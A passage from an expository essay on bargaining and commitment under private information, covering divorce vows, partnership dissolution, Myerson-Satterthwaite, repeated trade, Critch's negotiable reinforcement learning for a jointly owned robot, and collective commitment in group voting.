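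Kosoy's reply answers the claim that the vow makes divorce depend on both spouses wanting it, but is less convincing about how they would know which outcome they were in. The spouse who wants to leave has a reason to exaggerate the misery, and the other has a reason to deny it. A second reader doubted that anyone could think clearly about this with so much at stake. Kosoy rejected the idea that emotions prevent clear thinking, and added that two people who both keep the vow should come to agree. If one spouse has broken the vow, she said, the other may be able to leave without their agreement and still be consistent with it.

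Fault-based divorce shows that requiring people to prove they are entitled to leave can work worst for those who most need to. According to Stevenson and Wolfers, some spouses with good grounds couldn't produce enough evidence against a partner who denied everything, and many victims of abuse were probably afraid of what might happen during the trial. Couples who both wanted a divorce, by contrast, often got one by inventing adultery or abuse.

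Where the law allows unilateral divorce, the vow can hold only a spouse who feels bound by it. This limits the danger, but it would not have helped the reader who stayed out of guilt. The second reader suggested that the vow include conditions under which one spouse could leave without the other's consent, such as six months of therapy followed by a month apart that felt better. Both spouses can easily observe much of that, unlike how unhappy one of them is. About a third of American states have a similar condition in their divorce law, a required separation of between six months and five years. Required separation also discourages bluffing, since a spouse who only wanted better terms would have to live apart for months to make the threat of leaving believable.

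## A jointly owned asset whose owners' valuations change

When a couple divorce, usually only one can keep the house, and neither knows exactly how much the other wants it. Business partners face the same problem when one leaves the firm, as do neighbours who own a boat together and decide each spring who will have it for the summer. In these cases one owner can pay the other, which makes a bargain easier, but each has a reason to lie about what the asset is worth to them. A lasting agreement between them must specify what each will hold if they later fail to agree, and that default determines whether the asset can always go to the owner who values it more.

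### When one party owns everything

Suppose a good is worth s to its owner and b to a possible buyer, each knows only their own value, and the two values are independent. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if it is uncertain whether b is greater than s, no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- The good changes hands whenever b is greater than s, and never otherwise.
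- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever their value.
- Nobody outside subsidises the trade.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a short proof. The version below assumes that each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

1. One way to make honesty pay is to give each party the whole gain from trade. If b is greater than s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b, so each gains b − s. A lie could only cause a bad trade or prevent a good one.
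2. Trade produces the gain once, but both parties receive it. The procedure therefore loses b − s on every trade, or 1/6 on average if we count the occasions when they don't trade.
3. Fees for taking part could cover the loss. But a seller whose value is 1 knows she will never sell, and a buyer whose value is 0 knows he will never buy, so neither would pay anything. Nobody else can tell who these people are, so the fees have to be zero for everyone.
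4. Any other efficient procedure in which honesty is best gives the parties the same expected payoffs as this one, apart from a fixed amount for each. It therefore has the same shortfall.

If everybody knew that the buyer's value was above the seller's, the parties could always trade at a fixed price between the two ranges. Otherwise, some good trades must fail. In the example, the best possible procedure lets the parties trade only when the gain is more than 1/4, which captures 84% of the total gains. They can do this by each writing down a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. But they must accept the result, and in 22% of cases their offers reveal a gain that the rules don't let them take. Ausubel and colleagues doubt that real bargainers could leave such a gain untaken.

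### When both own a share

The seller in the proof knows she can only sell, so she always has a reason to overstate her value, and the buyer always has a reason to understate his. A part-owner might end up either buying or selling. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) showed that this uncertainty can make an efficient and honest procedure possible without a subsidy.

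We can derive their condition for two owners with shares r₁ and r₂ by the same method. The values v₁ and v₂ are again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a share r of the asset is worth r times the whole.

1. The asset goes to the owner who reports the higher value. The other receives money equal to that report. Both owners then end up with the higher of the two values, so honesty is best.
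2. The money paid out equals the higher value, which is 2/3 on average. Fees must cover this.
3. An owner with value v expects ½(1 + v²) from the procedure before paying the fee. By refusing to take part, he would keep a share worth rv.
4. The difference, ½(1 + v²) − rv, is smallest when v = r, where it is ½(1 − r²). This is the largest fee that every possible owner of that share would pay.
5. The two fees are enough if ½(1 − r₁²) + ½(1 − r₂²) ≥ 2/3, which means

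r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3

Since the shares add up to 1, each must lie between about 0.21 and 0.79.

| Shares | Largest possible fees, in total | Left over after paying out 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.710 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.590 | −0.077 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.500 | −0.167 |

The last row repeats the case of the seller and the buyer, with the same shortfall of 1/6. The owner who gains least from the procedure is the one whose value equals his share, r. He has the higher value with probability r, so on average he ends up with the share he has now, and he is as tempted to overstate his value as to understate it.

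Equal shares allow an efficient sale whenever the owners' values have the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, but sole ownership never does. The fraction of possible divisions that allow an efficient sale rises with the number of owners. In the uniform example, it is 58% for two owners, 93% for four and 99% for six.

The Coase theorem, which predicted that divorce law would change who pays but not who divorces, therefore requires the parties to know each other's valuations. There is some evidence that initial ownership matters for a long time. *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships* (Loertscher and Wasser, 2019) cites a study of land in the US state of Georgia. For 50 to 80 years after settlement, original parcel size predicted farm size almost one for one, and the effect disappeared only after 150 years. Private information is only one possible reason for this persistence,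 since legal fees and attachment to the land also discourage sales.

Cramton and his co-authors began with a similar case, the US Federal Communications Commission's plan to give out mobile telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owned a share of 1/n, and the applicants could have found an efficient owner among themselves. After the draw, one of them would own everything, and Cramton and his co-authors point out that the result would be inefficient even if the winner could resell.

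### Bids, and the risk of losing

Instead of reporting their values to an arbitrator, the owners can use a bidding game that Cramton and his co-authors propose. Two equal owners make sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. In the uniform example, the best bid for an owner who values the asset at v is v²/2, so the owner who values it more always gets it. If the shares are unequal, the smaller owner first makes a fixed payment to the larger one, which is 0.1 for shares of 0.7 and 0.3.

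Many partnership contracts use a simpler rule, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. This can give the asset to the partner who values it less. If the shares are equal, a partner whose value is 0.8 does best to name a price of 0.65 for the whole, since he might have to sell at it. If the other partner's value is 0.7, she will then buy him out.

In all these results, participation is voluntary only in that each owner expects to gain before knowing the other's value. If the owners' values are 0.80 and 0.78, their bids in the first game are 0.320 and 0.304. The loser values her half share at 0.39 but receives only 0.016 for it. Before the bidding she expected a payoff of 0.47, so she was right to take part, but she would refuse the result if she could. The couple's default, which was their previous agreement, would not have allowed such a loss.

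A different auction reduces this risk. The higher bidder buys the other's half at a price based on the average of the two bids, and in the same example the loser receives 0.347. Cramton and colleagues show that such auctions also give the asset to the owner who values it most, but only when the shares are close to equal.

### Changing one's own valuation

If a procedure makes honest bidding each owner's best strategy, an owner also gains nothing by altering his own preferences, at least if the other owner doesn't notice the change. A neighbour who makes himself love the boat more will bid as if he were overstating his old value. Judged by his old preferences, that can't be better than bidding honestly.

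The procedure does correctly reward an investment that really makes the boat more useful to him. With equal shares, an owner with value v expects ½v² + 1/6 after all payments, so raising v by a small amount h adds vh to his payoff. The investment adds the same amount to the owners' combined payoff, because v is also his chance of having the higher value. The other owner's average payoff stays at 1/3 whatever v is.

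Unlike the Nash solution, these procedures can adjust to drift without also rewarding alteration, because the owners can pay each other and a unit of money is worth the same to each of them at all times.

### A default at the expected decision

Equal shares suit two owners with the same prospects, but other cases need a more general rule. Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, show that for any procedure in which each party does best by being honest, nobody has a reason to refuse to take part if the default is a lottery with the same probabilities as the procedure's outcomes. This result assumes that the parties' private information is independent. It also requires either that each party's information affects only their own value, or that the values depend on each other in a suitably aligned way, which they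 call congruence.

The reason is easiest to see when each owner's value depends only on his own information. This simplified argument does not come from the paper. An owner could take part and report a random value, drawn from the other owner's beliefs about his true value. Since she is honest and her value is independent of his, his chances would then be exactly those of the default lottery. An honest report is at least as good for him as a random one, so taking part honestly is at least as good for him as the default.

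Few people would want a contract that could assign their house by lottery. Segal and Whinston show that the average of the efficient decisions also works as a default if the total surplus is convex in the decision, meaning that a compromise is worth no more in total than a gamble between the two extremes with the same average. Ownership shares satisfy this condition when half the asset is worth half as much as the whole. The condition fails if both owners of a shared boat would rather have it for half the summer each than toss a coin for it, and the default may then be too attractive to give up.

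If one owner's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the other's anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the first has the higher value 70% of the time. Their agreement should therefore give the first owner a share of 0.7, although the method above shows that any share from about 0.37 to 0.88 would work. Like this share, the default quantity p in the contract between buyer and seller was an average of later efficient decisions, but it was chosen to encourage the right investment.

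The rule may not hold when one owner has information that affects what the asset is worth to the other. For example, a partner who runs the business may know about faults that would lower the business's value to both partners. Loertscher and Wasser report that Fieseler and colleagues (2003) found that an efficient procedure may be impossible in such cases, however the shares are divided.

### Compared with the last agreement

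The last agreement is a poor default for the boat if the owners' values change completely each year. Whoever won last year would start this year's talks owning the whole boat, so the two would bargain as seller and buyer. If they consider only the current year, they can achieve an average total value of at most 0.641, compared with 0.667 if each starts with half and 0.5 if they never trade. Starting with one owner instead of equal shares therefore loses 16% of the gains from trade, but only 4% of the total value.

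The two defaults are closer when values change less often. Suppose last year's values were 0.8 and 0.4, both owners know this, and each value has a 20% chance of being replaced by a new one. Last year's winner will have the higher value again with probability 0.884, so the expected decision gives that owner a share of 0.884. If each value has a 50% chance of changing, the share falls to 0.725. If values never change, the share is 1, as in the last agreement, so the previous-agreement default is the limiting case of Segal and Whinston's when preferences stay the same.

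But updating the share every year would give each owner a reason to exaggerate in order to start from a better position the next year, because the figure of 0.884 depends on the values they revealed last time. It seems safer to fix the shares at the beginning, using only what both know then. The neighbours could do this by permanently owning half the boat each and renting it to each other for a summer at a time.

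### Trading every year

People who expect to deal with each other for years may trade efficiently even from a bad default, because they would lose later gains by refusing. Suppose a seller has a new item to offer the same buyer every year, the value each places on the item changes completely from year to year, and a party who refuses to take part ends the relationship. The procedure that gives each of them the whole gain from trade runs an average deficit of 1/6 a year, which they cover by each paying a fee of 1/12 every year.

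A seller whose value is 1 this year gains nothing from the current round and pays 1/12. In each later year, she expects to gain 1/6 and pay 1/12. She therefore stays if her discount factor is at least 1/2. Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, found the same threshold for efficient trade when the parties must balance their budget only on average.

Someone must then hold the fees from years without trade and cover the losses in years with large gains. If the payments have to balance every year, Athey and Miller find that efficient trade is impossible under their honesty condition, and that for many distributions the parties can do no better than a fixed price each year. In the uniform example, a fixed price of 1/2 captures three-quarters of the gains.

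Persistent values make the problem worse, since a seller who doesn't want to sell this year probably won't want to next year either. Let ρ be the probability that a value stays the same from one year to the next, and let the parties decide only once, at the start, whether to join for good. If δ is the discount factor, the seller whose value is 1 will join if

δ(2 − ρ) ≥ 1

δ again has to be at least 1/2 if values change completely, and at least 0.83 if 80% of values carry over. If values never change, no party that discounts the future at all is patient enough.

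Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, derive the exact condition for efficient, voluntary trade without a subsidy in a much more general setting. The parties' expectations must be similar enough, which limits how persistent values can be and how much each party can privately know about how their own value will change.

Skrzypacz and Toikka also find that trading more often doesn't always help, even when greater patience would. In the simple formula, suppose δ and ρ are both 0.8 for a year. Then δ(2 − ρ) is 0.96, and the arrangement just fails. Raising δ to 0.9 would make it work. Trading every month would raise the discount factor between trades to 0.98, but it would also raise the chance that a value stays the same until the next trade to 0.98, so the arrangement would still fail.

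### One policy for every circumstance

The owners could agree once on what to do in every circumstance, as Kosoy's vows require, instead of bargaining each year. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two owners who choose a policy for a shared AI system, such as a household robot, before it starts to act for them. The owners have different utility functions and beliefs about the world, and they still disagree even though each knows what the other believes.

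One might expect the machine to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that they settle at the start. Critch proves that this is generally inefficient when beliefs differ. An efficient policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where each owner's expected utility is calculated using that owner's own beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over everything the machine might observe, so the machine can choose the best action for each observation separately. After observing o, it should maximise

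w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

Here P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities the owners assigned to o in advance. Each owner's weight therefore shifts in proportion to how well that owner predicted what the machine observed.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. If they begin with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

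Small differences in belief can have large effects over time. Suppose one owner thinks an event happens on 60% of days and the other thinks 50%, and they start with equal weights. If it happens on 12 of the first 20 days, the first owner has 60% of the weight. If that rate continues through day 100, the first owner has 88%.

Whether an agreement like this lasts depends on what happens if the owners bargain again and fail to reach a new deal. When the cake looks red, Bob would like to renegotiate, and he could insist on half if that were what he would get without a new deal. If the default is the policy they already agreed on, Alice can refuse, and the robot carries out the bet they both wanted.

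The theorem doesn't cover changes in preferences because U₁ and U₂ are the owners' utility functions when they sign. If Alice later loses her taste for cake, the robot will still give it to her whenever her old utility function and the current weights require it. The weights shift only toward the owner whose beliefs better predicted the observations, so a change in taste alone doesn't affect them. If the owners share the same beliefs, the weights never change. The robot also couldn't replace Alice's old function with her new one until the owners agreed on the new one's scale, as spouses would have to under the limited-commitment rule.

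They could instead treat Alice's later tastes as another fact about the world and make the policy depend on them. That would be efficient if she already cared about satisfying whatever tastes she will have. But it could also reward her for exaggerating or changing her tastes, just as the wife could be rewarded for doing so if the couple agree to live in the city whenever she prefers it strongly enough.

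Critch's theorem also leaves the starting weights open, so a policy that ignores Bob entirely can still be efficient. Another open question is how to choose a policy when the owners may misreport their beliefs and preferences, or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal.

### When a group cannot agree to commit

A larger group may fail to settle on any policy, even if some alternative would be better for everybody than what the group would otherwise do. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2015) illustrates the problem with the metro in Rome, where digging often uncovers ancient ruins. The city first votes on whether to dig. If the builders find ruins, it votes again on whether to finish the metro or preserve the ruins. The voters form three groups of equal size, and the table shows each group's expected payoffs when the chance of finding ruins is one half.

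| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't dig | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dig, and always finish the metro | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Dig, but preserve any ruins | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Groups B and C would vote to preserve any ruins found. Group A foresees this and joins group C in voting against digging, so the city never starts. A and B would vote for a promise to finish the metro even if ruins are found, over not digging. But B and C prefer a promise to preserve the ruins, and A and C prefer not digging to that. Each policy loses a vote to another, so allowing the city to commit doesn't settle which policy it chooses.

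Roessler and his co-authors prove that this holds generally. Suppose some policy would beat what the group does without commitment. Wherever the policy prescribes a decision that those with the power to make it would reject, we can replace that decision with the one they want. Each new version wins a vote against the previous one, and the last version is what the group does without commitment. The original policy beats that last version, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

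The proof assumes what Roessler and colleagues call power consistency. If two policies differ only in one later decision, the people who could impose that decision when the time comes must also be able to choose between the two policies now. They also show that the condition is necessary. Whenever it fails, the group can, for some preferences, agree on a commitment that improves on what it would do without one.

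Payments could help in the Roman example. Digging and preserving the ruins has the largest total payoff, 1.5, and if group B gave A and C one unit each, every group would gain 0.5. That deal would be safe if any change required every group's consent, but under majority rule two groups could still combine to take the third's gain.

Two owners who must both sign are in a better position than the voters, because neither owner alone can replace a single clause of a proposed policy, even one about a decision that owner could have blocked when it arose. Power consistency therefore fails, and a commitment can be worth making.

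It also fails when people bind their own future selves, because the later selves don't vote on the policy. Roessler and his co-authors point out that the commitment then looks valuable only to the selves who made it. Kosoy's original vow binds a couple this way, but her amendment lets the later spouses replace the policy only if both agree.
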